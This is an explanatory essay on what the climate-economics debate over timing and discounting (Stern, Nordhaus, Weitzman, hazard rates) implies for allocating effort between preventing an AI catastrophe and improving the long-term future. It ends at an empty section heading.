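# Acting now or later on AI risk: what the debate over the timing of climate action can teach

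## The timing question in climate policy and in AI

Climate policy and AI policy both involve spending money and effort now to avoid a harm that may come later. For more than three decades, economists have compared paths that cut greenhouse gas emissions slowly at first with paths that cut them hard from the start. People who work on the risks of advanced AI face a similar question about timing. Some want nearly all effort to go into preventing a catastrophe in the next few years, such as humanity permanently losing control of AI systems. Others would reserve some for improving the long-term future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe. The climate debate is useful here because economists had to say exactly what makes early action better than late action, and anyone can check whether those conditions hold for AI.

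### Gradual or early cuts in emissions

Timing matters more for carbon dioxide than for most local air pollution because carbon dioxide accumulates. Sulfur dioxide and soot stay in the air for days, so a country that cleans up ten years late suffers ten more years of pollution, and then the harm stops growing. The economist Lawrence Goulder notes in *Timing Is Everything* (2020) that even if all human emissions stopped today, the atmospheric concentration of carbon dioxide would take one to three centuries to fall to its pre-industrial level. Damage depends on the accumulated stock, so it can keep rising while yearly emissions fall. Some of the damage, such as sea level rise and the loss of species, is irreversible. The stock is already close to levels that would do very large damage.

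Using estimates from the UN's climate science panel (IPCC), Goulder puts the stock of carbon dioxide at 2,200 gigatonnes at the start of 2018. On the middle estimate of how strongly temperature responds, warming would reach 1.5°C at 2,780 gigatonnes. The world was emitting 42 gigatonnes a year, and at that rate it would emit the remaining 580 gigatonnes in just under 14 years. The time would be 20 years if temperature responds more weakly, or 10 if it responds more strongly. The pledges that countries made in Paris in 2015 would lengthen these times by only about a tenth.

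This has to be weighed against the cost of abatement, which means cutting emissions below what they would otherwise be. The costs come immediately, while the benefits are spread over centuries and go mostly to people not yet born. Cheaper methods may become available if we wait, but emissions in the meantime stay in the atmosphere, and a late start means faster and more expensive cuts to reach the same target. So the choice is between schedules for cutting emissions. Dietz and Stern (2009) point out in *On the Timing of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reductions* that "act now" versus "wait and see" is a false dichotomy, since every sensible proposal includes some cuts in the near term.

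The best-known gradual schedule is what the Yale economist William Nordhaus calls the climate-policy ramp, with modest emissions cuts at first and sharp ones later. *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2006) explains the reasoning. Because capital earns a return, a society does best by investing first where the return is highest, which for now mostly means equipment, education and research, including research on low-carbon energy. As people grow richer, it becomes efficient to move money into cutting emissions. Nordhaus worked this out with DICE, a model that links economic growth to emissions, warming and damage and then searches for the path with the highest total welfare, with later welfare counting for less. In the 2006 version, that path had cuts of 6 percent in 2005, 14 percent in 2050 and 25 percent in 2100. The matching price on emissions began at about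 $17 per ton of carbon and reached $270 by 2100.

Nordhaus was replying to the *Stern Review*, a 2006 British government report led by the economist Nicholas Stern. It called for sharp, immediate cuts in emissions. It estimated that inaction would cost the equivalent of at least 5 percent of world output every year, "now and forever", and possibly 20 percent. It put the harm from a ton of carbon at $311, nearly twenty times the DICE estimate. Nordhaus traced most of that gap to how little the *Review* discounted the future.

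The two proposals can be compared by their control rates, the share of business-as-usual emissions that policy removes. By 2008 Nordhaus's model put the best rate for 2050 at about 0.25, up from 0.14 two years earlier. The *Stern Review* put the 2050 rate at 0.6 to 0.65 if the world was to hold greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent, and at 0.85 to hold them at 450.

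The ramp leads to a hotter world as well as a later start. Dietz and Stern follow Nordhaus's path past 2050 and find that carbon dioxide alone reaches 586 parts per million in 2100 and peaks near 700 around 2175. With other gases added, the peak probably exceeds 900. Their own analysis gives a 7 percent chance of eventual warming of 5°C if the world stabilises at 550 parts per million, 24 percent at 650 and nearly even odds at 750. Dietz and Stern were defending the *Review*, but the carbon dioxide concentrations come from Nordhaus's model.

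Results from DICE, the model behind the ramp, now support earlier action than they once did. In 2023, Barrage and Nordhaus reported in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* that the best policy in a revised DICE limits warming to a significantly lower temperature than before, and that the estimated dollar cost of the harm from each ton is much higher. They had changed the discount rates, the carbon cycle and most other major parts of the model, so the new results don't show that any particular one of Stern's arguments was right.

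### Preventing an AI catastrophe and improving what follows

With AI, the dispute is partly about what the effort should achieve. For years the standard advice to people who care about the very long run was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb, "Maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that this rule leaves out part of the value at stake and offers a formula that shows which part.

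Take some action and compare it with a baseline in which the same time or money goes to waste. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe on the baseline and P₁ the chance with the action. Let K₀ and K₁ be the expected value of the future in each case, on the condition that no catastrophe happens. The gain in expected value is then

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The paper calls the left-hand term existential impact, which is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe times the value of the future if catastrophe is avoided. The right-hand term is trajectory impact, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe times the change in that value. If the future after a catastrophe is worth zero, the total gain is P₁K₁ − P₀K₀, and adding and subtracting P₁K₀ gives the formula.

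In the paper's example, terrorists have gained bioweapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1 percent. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making the future 5 percent less valuable at every later time. The chance of survival would rise from P₀ = 0.99 to P₁ = 1, and the value of the future if humanity survives would fall from K₀ = 100 to K₁ = 95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 100, a gain of 1, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100), a loss of 5. The world government therefore makes the future worse by 4 points, but someone following Maxipok would still choose it. It would break even only if the risk it removed were 5 percent.

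In AI, the two terms correspond to two kinds of work. Catastrophe prevention, such as research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, lowers the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Trajectory improvement makes the long-term future better if no such catastrophe happens. Examples in *Beyond Existential Risk* include spreading power among the institutions that will govern advanced AI, and writing treaties on space resources so that they lapse unless governments renew them. A few measures do both. For example, an international cap on computing power could leave more time for safety research and for people to deliberate about what they want.

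The paper defines catastrophe more broadly than this, counting a stable global totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe even if humans run it. For a question about AI, it is simpler to limit catastrophe to extinction or loss of control to AI, and to represent a human dictatorship by a very low K.

Work to raise the chance of survival and work to improve the future make each other more valuable. A reform that would improve the future by 5 points if humanity survives is worth 4.5 points today when the chance of survival is 90 percent, but only 2.5 when it is 50 percent. Raising the chance of survival is likewise worth more when the future would be better.

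Whether trajectory improvement deserves any of the budget depends on how much surviving futures differ in value. Bostrom thought the idea of existential risk was most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and he suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would move towards the best course over time. If so, K₁ hardly ever differs from K₀ and only prevention matters. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that different groups may end up controlling different shares of the universe's resources and use them well or badly, so the total value could be anywhere between almost nothing and the best possible. That seems a strong reply, since it holds even if some of those groups find the ideal use, though the paper grants that the matter isn't obvious.

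### The two problems side by side

| | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What accumulates | Greenhouse gases, in parts per million | Dangerous capability, and defences against it; neither has an agreed unit |
| What counts as abatement | Emitting less than business as usual | Safety research, safeguards, slower development |
| Who decides | Governments and billions of emitters | A handful of companies, and perhaps a dozen or two states |
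| How long the horizon is | Decades to centuries | Possibly a few years to a catastrophe; no clear limit on what follows |
| What cannot be undone | Sea level rise, loss of species | Extinction, permanent loss of control, value lock-in |

Value lock-in, in the last row, is an event after which certain values, institutions or holders of power become effectively permanent.

The match is weakest in the top row. The closest AI equivalent to a stock comes from *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the Australian economist and politician Andrew Leigh, published by the Australian Treasury. Leigh treats the chance of extinction as rising with a stock of dangerous capability and falling with a stock of defensive capacity. Effort can slow the growth of capability or add to defence. This is a good way to organise the problem, but nobody can measure either stock, and nobody knows how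 a given amount of both translates into a probability. Goulder's countdown to 1.5°C has no equivalent in AI, because such a countdown needs a measured stock, a threshold, and decades of data connecting them.

Leigh's two stocks also show that "abatement" covers different activities in the two fields. In climate policy, it means slowing the build-up of carbon. Much AI safety work lets capability grow and tries to make defence grow faster, which is closer to climate adaptation, such as building sea walls. Only deliberately slowing AI development resembles cutting emissions.

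That difference matters for cost. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from 2023, calls the dollar cost of AI safety measures trivial beside the trillions it takes to rebuild the world's energy system. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate practitioner, considers restraint far harder to argue for in AI, because nobody ever claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. These judgements are compatible, because research and testing are cheap by climate standards, while slowing down could mean losing very large benefits that people never get to see. The same worry came up in July 2026, when a group of leading economists called for immediate action to steer AI. *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), an Axios report, gives the counterargument that governments acting early against unknown risks might block transformative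 gains in living standards.

*Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that the small number of decision-makers in AI may make the problem more tractable, at least for now. They still have an incentive to leave the work to others. Leigh's lecture describes human survival as a global public good. Every country gains when one country pays for safer AI, so each has reason to hope that another will pay, a difficulty familiar to climate negotiators.

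AI poses two allocation problems where the main climate dispute had one. Early and late cuts in emissions serve the same goal, a lower concentration of greenhouse gases, so the dispute is about when to make them. AI also involves a choice between prevention and trajectory improvement, which is work on the shape of the future. Prevention is sometimes the more urgent of the two, but a fund might do it late by saving its money to pay for safety research during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research and compresses decades of technical progress into a few years. Trajectory work can have an early deadline. For example, a clause that makes a treaty on space resources expire has to be in the text before governments sign it. *Beyond Existential Risk* names the arrival of AI with general human-level abilities as a key moment of lock-in, so some trajectory work may be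 due at about the same time as prevention.

### Who has compared AI with climate change

Climate is one of many comparisons made for AI, and not the most common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of academic work, finds the comparison with nuclear technology particularly prevalent, especially in proposals about global catastrophe. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, used the climate comparison in October 2023, when he said the world must take AI risk as seriously as the climate crisis and must act without delay, according to a Guardian report that Slashdot carried as *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*. He proposed starting with a body like the IPCC. Nearly three years later, Chatonsky (2026) argued in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* that the world was taking only one of these two risks seriously.

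Most of the lessons that writers on AI risk have borrowed are political. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protected the ozone layer, to three conditions: scientists agreed on the danger, industry had substitutes available, and poorer countries received money and technology. Scientists so far have little such agreement about AI safety. *Notes from the other existential risk* draws on the climate movement's mistakes. Campaigners treated 1.5°C as a cliff edge, then had to explain that they hadn't lost when 2024 became the first full year to exceed it. For years, they also dismissed adaptation as surrender. Wiener and Rowell's journal article *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk* (2025) is devoted to lessons from climate policy.

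Sceptics use the comparison too. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics* warns that economic models of AI could serve a policy agenda fixed in advance, as the institute believes climate models have. Its example is a paper by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman on regulating transformative technologies. This warning is a fair reason to ask for the assumptions behind any model, including models used to argue for waiting.

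People have drawn quite different advice about timing from the climate comparison. The 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* recommended a long game, similar in spirit to a policy ramp. It argued that the most serious risks would come in the middle and long run, so building organisations and political relationships should take priority over solving the risks directly. In 2026 an article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, called AI "climate change on steroids" and argued that efforts to reduce the risk must begin immediately. It used the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that even an unlikely catastrophe can justify strong policy if it is bad enough. But its case for urgency rested on a different premise, that some experts expect AI's worst dangers within several years, whereas the greatest climate risks are decades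 or centuries away.

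## Discounting the future

A discount rate is the percentage by which a gain or loss shrinks in present value for each year of delay. Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about emissions cuts largely because they disagreed about this rate. Because discounting compounds, the choice of rate greatly changes the present value of harm a century away but has much less effect on harm a few years away. The dispute may therefore matter little for work on AI risks expected within a few years, but a lot for work on more distant ones.

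### The Ramsey rule

Economists have two reasons to discount. Some give welfare less weight only because it comes later, which is pure time preference. Also, if people in the future are richer, an extra dollar will do less for them than it does for people now. The Ramsey rule, which goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey, adds the two together:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the social discount rate, which converts future consumption into present value. The rate of pure time preference is δ, the yearly growth of consumption per person is g, and η is the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, someone who consumes twice as much as another person benefits half as much from an extra dollar. If η is 2, they benefit a quarter as much.

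To derive the rule, suppose an extra unit of consumption adds c^(−η) to the welfare of a person who already consumes c. If consumption grows at rate g, people t years from now will consume e^(gt) times as much as people today, so an extra unit will do them only e^(−ηgt) times as much good. Pure time preference multiplies this by e^(−δt). The product is e^(−(δ + ηg)t), which is the discount factor for a constant rate of δ + ηg.

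Stern used a δ of 0.1 percent, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3 percent, so r = 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4 percent. The 0.1 percent accounts for the chance that humanity dies out, not for impatience.

Nordhaus changed his values of δ and η over time. In 2006 he used an η of 1 and a δ of 3 percent, falling slowly to about 1 percent over three centuries. With growth of 2 percent, that gives an initial discount rate of 5 percent. The figure people usually quote, about 5.5 percent, comes from his work of the following year and fits a δ of 1.5 percent, an η of 2 and growth of 2 percent. According to Karp (2009), in *Sacrifice, discounting and climate policy*, replacing those later values of δ and η with Stern's in Nordhaus's own model raised the near-term carbon price from $35 to $350 a ton and the best near-term cut in emissions from 14 to 53 percent.

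### Market returns or ethics

Kelleher (2019), in *Reflections on the 2018 Nobel Memorial Prize Awarded to William Nordhaus*, illustrates Nordhaus's argument about returns on capital with a government that can spend $100 today to prevent $1,000 of climate damage a century from now. If capital earns 6 percent a year, the same $100 would grow to roughly $40,000 by then. Investing the money could therefore leave people far better off, even though they would suffer the damage. On this view, the discount rate has to match the return on capital, whatever anyone thinks about fairness between generations.

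That last step needs an extra assumption. As Kelleher explains, the Ramsey formula gives the discount rate that follows from a society's δ and η, but this rate equals the return on capital only if society already saves as much as it would prefer to. Nordhaus assumes that it does, and works backwards from market returns to δ and η. Many pairs of values fit the same return. With a return of 5 percent and growth of 2 percent, δ could be 3 percent and η 1, or δ could be zero and η 2.5.

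Nordhaus reran his model with different values to show why this matters. When he lowered δ to 0.1 percent and changed nothing else, the best carbon price for 2005 rose from $17 a ton to $159. He then kept the low δ but raised η to 2.25, so that the model matched market returns again, and the price fell back to just under $20. So one can count future people's welfare almost equally and still arrive at a policy ramp, if one also gives a lot of weight to their being richer.

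Nordhaus's best-known objection to Stern's values is a thought experiment. Suppose scientists discover a wrinkle in the climate system that will reduce world output by 0.01 percent from 2200 onwards, forever. With Stern's values, it would be worth giving up 15 percent of a year's world consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove it. Nordhaus calls this absurd. The sum is so large because, under Stern's values, the present value of losing a fixed share of consumption falls by only 0.1 percent for each year the loss is delayed. A permanent loss therefore adds up to roughly a thousand times its yearly size. Removing a wrinkle that had only a 10 percent chance of existing would still be worth about $1 trillion, and nearly as much if it began in 2400. Nordhaus worried that governments reasoning this way might start wars now over shifts in power two centuries away.

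Stern's side rejects the appeal to markets. Dietz and Stern (2008) point out in *Why Economic Analysis Supports Strong Action on Climate Change* that market returns generally leave out environmental damage, and that markets provide very little information about investments over 50 to 150 years. Markets also show what individuals do with their own savings, not how much a generation values acting together to protect people a century later.

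"The market rate" is also ambiguous, because shares have returned about 7 percent a year and short-term government bills about 1 percent. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, calculated that explaining both returns in the standard theory would require a δ of 151 percent a year and an η of 150, which are too high to use. This weakens the case for inferring ethical weights from market prices, but not the simpler point that money spent on one project is unavailable for another.

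Dietz and Stern argue that using a positive δ in a collective decision across generations amounts to discrimination by date of birth. With δ at 2 percent, a person born in 1972 counts twice as much as one born in 2007, even if their incomes are the same. Nordhaus replies that treating all generations' welfare equally is only one defensible ethical view. Another is that each generation should leave at least as much capital, natural and human-made, as it inherited. A third is that we should do the most for the poorest generation, which is probably ours, and so should consume more. The birth-date argument still seems right about δ, because Nordhaus's alternatives are reasons to care how rich people are or what they inherit, not reasons to care less about someone for being born later.

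The choice of η is harder. Dietz and Stern test it by imagining a transfer of money from a rich person to someone with a fifth of the income. With an η of 2, the transfer is worth making even if 96 percent of the money is lost on the way. They take this as a sign that 2 is more egalitarian than most public decisions, and suggest a range of 1 to 1.5. They also concede that an η of 1 with a very low δ puts a very high weight on the future, and the wrinkle example relies on that weight.

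Kelleher thinks the two sides are partly answering different questions. Market rates help identify policies that would leave everyone better off, now and in the future. For example, people today could cut emissions and borrow to cover the cost, leaving their richer descendants to repay the debt. How much better off each generation should be is an ethical question. At a 2012 symposium, Nordhaus said he wished he had separated the two questions from the start. If they are separate, his path is efficient given what governments now seem to want, but "optimal" is too strong a word for it.

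### Uncertain rates and catastrophic tails

Dietz and Stern deny that low discounting alone produced their results. They ran the *Stern Review*'s model with two sets of ethical values, each with and without an allowance for risk. The table gives the present value of the harm from unchecked climate change, expressed as a permanent percentage loss of consumption.

| | Risk included | Risk ignored |
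|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1%, η = 1 | 10.9 | 3.5 |
| δ = 1.5%, η = 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Switching the ethical values changes the estimate by a factor of six to ten, while including risk changes it by only a factor of two to three. Each change has more effect when combined with the other. On these figures, the critics were right that the estimate depended mainly on discounting.

Weitzman agreed with the critics about Stern's parameters, but thought the conclusion might be right for other reasons. One is uncertainty about the discount rate. If there is an even chance that the correct rate is 6 percent or 1.4 percent, we should average the present value of a dollar under each rate, rather than discount at the average rate of 3.7 percent. A dollar in 100 years is worth about a quarter of a cent today at 6 percent and 25 cents at 1.4 percent. The average, about 12 cents, corresponds to a rate of 2 percent.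 Over long periods the lowest plausible rate dominates, because the higher ones contribute almost nothing to the average.

Weitzman's other reason is the risk of catastrophe. The UN climate panel's 2007 figures implied roughly a 3 percent chance of more than 6°C of warming within a century, and economists have no data on a world that warm. If they knew the average growth rate of consumption and how much it varies, the possible outcomes would follow a bell curve, and terrible ones would be too rare to matter much. But they have to estimate both from limited experience, and Weitzman showed that allowing for this uncertainty thickens the tails of the curve, making extreme outcomes more likely. With standard assumptions about welfare, the expected value of one extra guaranteed unit of future consumption then becomes infinite, so in principle the worst cases outweigh any discounting of the distant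 future.

A government can't use an infinite value to decide how much to spend, and Weitzman accepted that the force of the argument varies with how much people already know about the worst cases. He favoured cuts that increase gradually over Stern's immediate ones, along with serious research into detecting disasters early. But he recast climate spending as mainly insurance against ruin and only secondarily a way of moving consumption between generations.

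### What newer climate models recommend

The gap over discounting has narrowed since then. Barrage and Nordhaus's DICE-2023 uses a δ of 1 percent and an η of 1.5. With growth of 2 percent, the simple formula gives a discount rate of 4 percent, down from 5.5 percent.

Uncertainty has also become central to the research. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) asked which policy holds up best if nobody knows which climate-economy model is correct. They built 100 models by combining published components for population and growth, climate, abatement costs and damage. They found the best path of emissions cuts for each model, then tested every path in all 100 models. A path's regret in a given model is the welfare lost by following it instead of the best path for that model. They looked for the path whose largest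 regret was smallest.

The winning path brings net carbon dioxide emissions to zero in 2050. Peak warming on this path averages 2.2°C across the models and never exceeds 2.6°C, whereas some other combinations of path and model reach 5°C. A policy chosen by treating all the models as equally likely gets to zero nearly thirty years later. The dates differ because emitting 500 gigatonnes of carbon too much causes about four times as much regret, on average, as emitting 500 too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst case.

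The largest regrets occur where warming permanently slows economic growth. Karp describes an older calculation by the economist Kenneth Arrow that shows why. Suppose climate policy costs 1 percent of world output forever and raises growth from 1.3 to 1.4 percent a year. With an η of 2, the policy is worth adopting at any δ below 8.7 percent, which is far higher than any δ Nordhaus used.

Rennels and colleagues got the same main result with a δ of 0.5 percent and an η of 1 as with the higher DICE-2023 values. They didn't try Nordhaus's earlier rates, and they suspect that a high enough rate would weaken the result. Their study also gives less coverage to the risk of doing too much than to the risk of doing too little. It uses five versions of climate damage but only two of abatement costs, both from the same older edition of DICE. Fast cuts would probably look somewhat less safe with a wider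 range of costs.

### Near losses and distant gains from AI

How much the discount rate matters for AI work depends on when the harm or benefit arrives. This table uses Stern's rate of 1.4 percent and Nordhaus's rate of 5.5 percent, both compounded continuously.

| | Value at 1.4% | Value at 5.5% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 100 in 5 years | 93 | 76 | 1.2 |
| Loss of 100 in 100 years | 25 | 0.4 | 60 |
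| Gain of 1 a year from year 20, forever | 54 | 6 | 9 |

Stern and Nordhaus would differ by about a fifth on the value of a loss five years away, far less than people differ about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Nordhaus's discount rate therefore gives little support for delaying catastrophe prevention. Their dispute still matters a lot for trajectory improvement, where the gain is permanent. At Stern's rate of 1.4 percent, a third of that gain's value comes from benefits more than a century away, compared with about 1 percent at Nordhaus's higher rate.

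The discount rate also matters less because an AI catastrophe has no fixed date. Karp compares two threats that would each permanently reduce welfare by 100 units a year. One strikes in exactly 200 years. Raising δ from 1 to 3 percent cuts the annual payment worth making to avoid this threat by a factor of 55. The other could strike at any time, with a 1 in 200 chance each year. The same change in δ cuts the payment for this one only from 33 to 14, because much of the danger lies in the near future. If the chance is 1 in 20 each year, the same formula gives a drop from 83 to 63.

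These comparisons overlook a limit that Dietz and Stern stress. Discount rates are meant for small changes around an assumed path of growth, and extinction would end that path. The opportunity-cost argument also fails here, because it relies on investing the money elsewhere and using it to compensate the people harmed, and after extinction nobody would be left to receive the $40,000. The right comparison is between total welfare with and without the catastrophe. Only δ applies to that comparison, because the growth term discounts extra consumption rather than welfare.

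On that measure, δ matters even for a catastrophe expected soon, if future generations count. Suppose welfare would otherwise run at a constant 1 a year forever, and extinction would end it in year 5. The present value of the loss is about 995 with a δ of 0.1 percent, 62 at 1.5 percent and 29 at 3 percent. The choice of δ therefore affects how much humanity should spend on its long-term future, but it has much less effect on how to divide that spending. The value of making life 5 percent better forever from year 20 also falls as δ rises. Relative to the value of preventing extinction in year 5, it falls by only about a third when δ goes from 0.1 to 3 percent, so a high δ favours prevention over trajectory improvement, but not overwhelmingly.

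### Spending on AI risk for people alive today

The case for prevention doesn't depend on how much future generations count. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates what people should spend if they care only about those already alive. US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per head. Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent and led the United States to give up nearly 4 percent of its output.

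How much to spend on safety depends on how well the spending works, as well as on willingness to pay. In Jones's model, the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the product of three numbers: the effectiveness of spending, the size of the risk, and the value of a life in years of consumption. He cautiously guesses that 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its level, which gives an effectiveness of 0.01. With a 1 percent risk and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the ratio is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

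The full model gives much larger figures. Its baseline assumes a 1 percent risk over ten years, half of which spending could remove. Spending a year's output would eliminate half of that removable part. On these assumptions, people should spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade, or 8.3 percent if the risk is 0.5 percent. Jones also ran the model many times with random draws of the uncertain inputs. The recommended spending averaged above 8 percent of output, and most draws justified at least 1 percent.

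Some draws justified spending nothing, mostly those that combined a low risk with ineffective spending. For example, at the baseline, removing all the removable risk is worth 60 percent of a year's output, and Jones's approximate formula subtracts 20 percentage points because spending is only partly effective. If spending a whole year's output removed a tenth of the removable risk instead of half, the formula would subtract 100 points, so people should spend nothing.

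Discounting affects the result less than the size of the risk does. Raising Jones's discount rate from 1 to 3 percent a year would lower the 60 to about 49, while halving the risk would lower it to 30. The result depends most on how well safety spending works. Jones had no data on that, so he let it range from useless to almost perfectly effective. His calculation supports a large budget if there are good ways to spend it.

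Jones's 1 percent is low compared with the survey he cites, in which more than 2,500 AI researchers gave a median estimate of existential risk of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At those odds, catastrophe is more than a tail risk, and we can argue for insurance without relying on Weitzman's infinite expected losses.

### When AI speeds up growth

AI could also change the discount rate, because it depends partly on growth. If consumption per person grew by 10 percent a year, Stern's δ and η would give a rate of 10.1 percent, well above the one Nordhaus used for climate. Nordhaus's would give 21.5 percent. At Stern's new rate, the permanent gain of 1 a year from year 20 would be worth 1.3, down from 54, because people would be so much richer that an extra unit would matter little to them.

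Extra consumption is worth less to richer people, which is a reason to put less effort now into making future people richer. This reason applies less to improvements that grow with the economy. A change that raises all future consumption by 5 percent adds more units as consumption grows, and with an η of 1 this exactly offsets the lower value of each unit. With an η of 2 it offsets only part of that loss in value, so fast growth still reduces the present value of the change.

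Growth can make some things more valuable. Dietz and Stern note that if incomes rise while the environment deteriorates, people will be willing to pay much more for what remains of it. Jones finds that life also becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer. The same may hold for political freedom, or for a say in how powerful AI is used, if money can't buy them back later.

Nobody knows whether such growth will come, so Weitzman's point about averaging applies here too. If the discount rate is equally likely to be 10.1 percent or 1.4 percent, the effective rate is about 4.1 percent over 20 years and about 2.1 percent over a century. Futures without the boom count for more in the average because an extra unit of consumption is worth most in them.

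## Hazard rates and the chance that the future arrives

Stern sets pure time preference at 0.1 percent to represent the yearly chance of extinction. This is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A constant hazard works exactly like a discount rate, but many hazards change over time, and people can alter some of them. Treating such a hazard as a discount rate gives the wrong answer about when to act.

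### From a yearly hazard to a chance of survival

A society that faces a hazard of h in one year survives that year with a probability of about 1 − h, which for small h is very close to e^(−h). To survive many years it has to survive each of them in turn, so the probabilities multiply and the hazards in the exponent add up:

S(T) = e^(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T))

Here S(T) is the chance of surviving T years, and h₁, h₂ and so on are the yearly hazards. At Stern's rate, the hazards sum to 0.1 over a century, so the chance of surviving the century is e^(−0.1), or 0.905. A yearly rate that looks negligible therefore implies nearly a 10 percent chance of extinction within a century. The table shows the chance of survival at this and two other constant rates.

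| Yearly hazard | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |

Nearly all of Stern's hazard rate has to come from human activity. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural hazards to humanity amount to less than 1 in 870,000 a year, based on the record of large natural catastrophes and on how long other mammal species survive. Stern's rate is at least 870 times higher.

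Nobody knows the true hazard rate, so, as with discount rates, it matters how we average the possibilities. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 0.001 percent a year, forever. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years is almost zero at the higher rate and 90 percent at the lower one, which averages to 45 percent. Averaging the two rates first would wrongly give 0.6 percent. Over very long periods, the chance of survival depends mostly on how likely it is that the hazard is very low or will become so.

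### Three separate assumptions

Arguments about hazards often treat three assumptions as one, though any of them can be false while the others are true. The assumptions are that the hazard stays constant, that nobody can change it, and that it arises just from time passing.

A total hazard of 0.2 over a century could be spread evenly, at 0.2 percent a year, or concentrated in the first ten years, at 2 percent a year. The chance of surviving the century is 82 percent either way. Someone who starts work on prevention in year 50 can still affect half of the hazard if it is spread evenly, but none of it if it was concentrated, because it ended forty years earlier.

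Stern's calculation assumes that no amount of spending changes the 0.1 percent. That would be a strange assumption to make about AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build AI with general human-level abilities. The risk in the model depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as on the technology. Above a certain market size, companies race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value. Consolidating the industry, regulating resources or having a cautious public developer enter the race can improve welfare in some cases. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers a representative person who weighs the benefits of transformative AI against the risk of extinction. This person would spend substantially on lowering the risk, and in some cases would rather not build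 the technology at all.

The remaining assumption is about whether the danger comes from staying at a level of technology or from advancing to a new one. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays at a given level. For example, every extra year that countries keep nuclear weapons ready to launch brings another chance of war. Step risk comes with each advance to a new level, however fast the world makes it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. Their examples, in slides from January 2025, are a frontier virology laboratory and the building of an AI with "unknown but immediate impact".

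Suppose the world has to pass through ten levels of technology and spends ten years at each, with a state risk of 0.5 percent a year and a step risk of 2 percent for each advance. Over the whole period, the state risk adds up to a hazard of 0.5 and the step risk to 0.2. Going twice as fast cuts the total state risk to 0.25 and leaves the total step risk at 0.2.

Climate tipping points can follow either pattern. If the yearly chance that an ice sheet collapses depends on how warm the planet is, the risk recurs every year even if the temperature holds steady. If the ice sheet instead collapses as soon as warming passes some unknown threshold, a world that has reached 1.5°C without a collapse faces no further risk until it gets warmer.

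AI probably brings both kinds of risk. Training a system more capable than any earlier one is a step risk. If many people can use AI to design a pathogen, that is a state risk, and the danger lasts until someone builds a defence.

### Fixed and alterable hazards in environmental economics

Environmental economists were studying these questions well before the *Stern Review*. Cropper (1976), in *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, treated an irreversible catastrophe as an event that cuts short a society's planning period. Clarke and Reed (1994), in *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, made the risk avoidable. In their model, the hazard depends on the concentration of pollution and never falls as pollution builds up, so a society affects its own hazard when it decides how much to pollute.

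A society that might be destroyed whatever it does has less reason to protect its climate, and this can change the best policy. Suppose a cut in emissions reduces welfare by 60 units now and prevents ordinary damage of 1 unit a year forever. With pure time preference of 1 percent a year and no hazard, the benefit is 1/0.01, or 100 units, so the cut is worth making. If there is also a hazard of 1 percent a year that nobody can alter, the benefit falls to 1/0.02, or 50 units, and the cut is no longer worth making.

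The answer is very different if emissions cause the hazard and the same cut would lower it from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. If total welfare is 1,000 units a year, the value of the whole future rises from 1,000/0.02 to 1,000/0.019, a gain of about 2,600 units. The ordinary damage is small by comparison. An alterable hazard can therefore justify much deeper cuts than a fixed hazard of the same size, and earlier ones, since carbon dioxide emitted today would go on raising the hazard for centuries.

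However, a larger hazard doesn't always justify more effort. The benefit of reducing a hazard depends on the size of the reduction and on how much future there is to save. Reducing a hazard from 5 percent to 4.9 percent would gain only about 280 units, because a society in that much danger probably has a short future anyway.

### What a high risk does to the value of prevention

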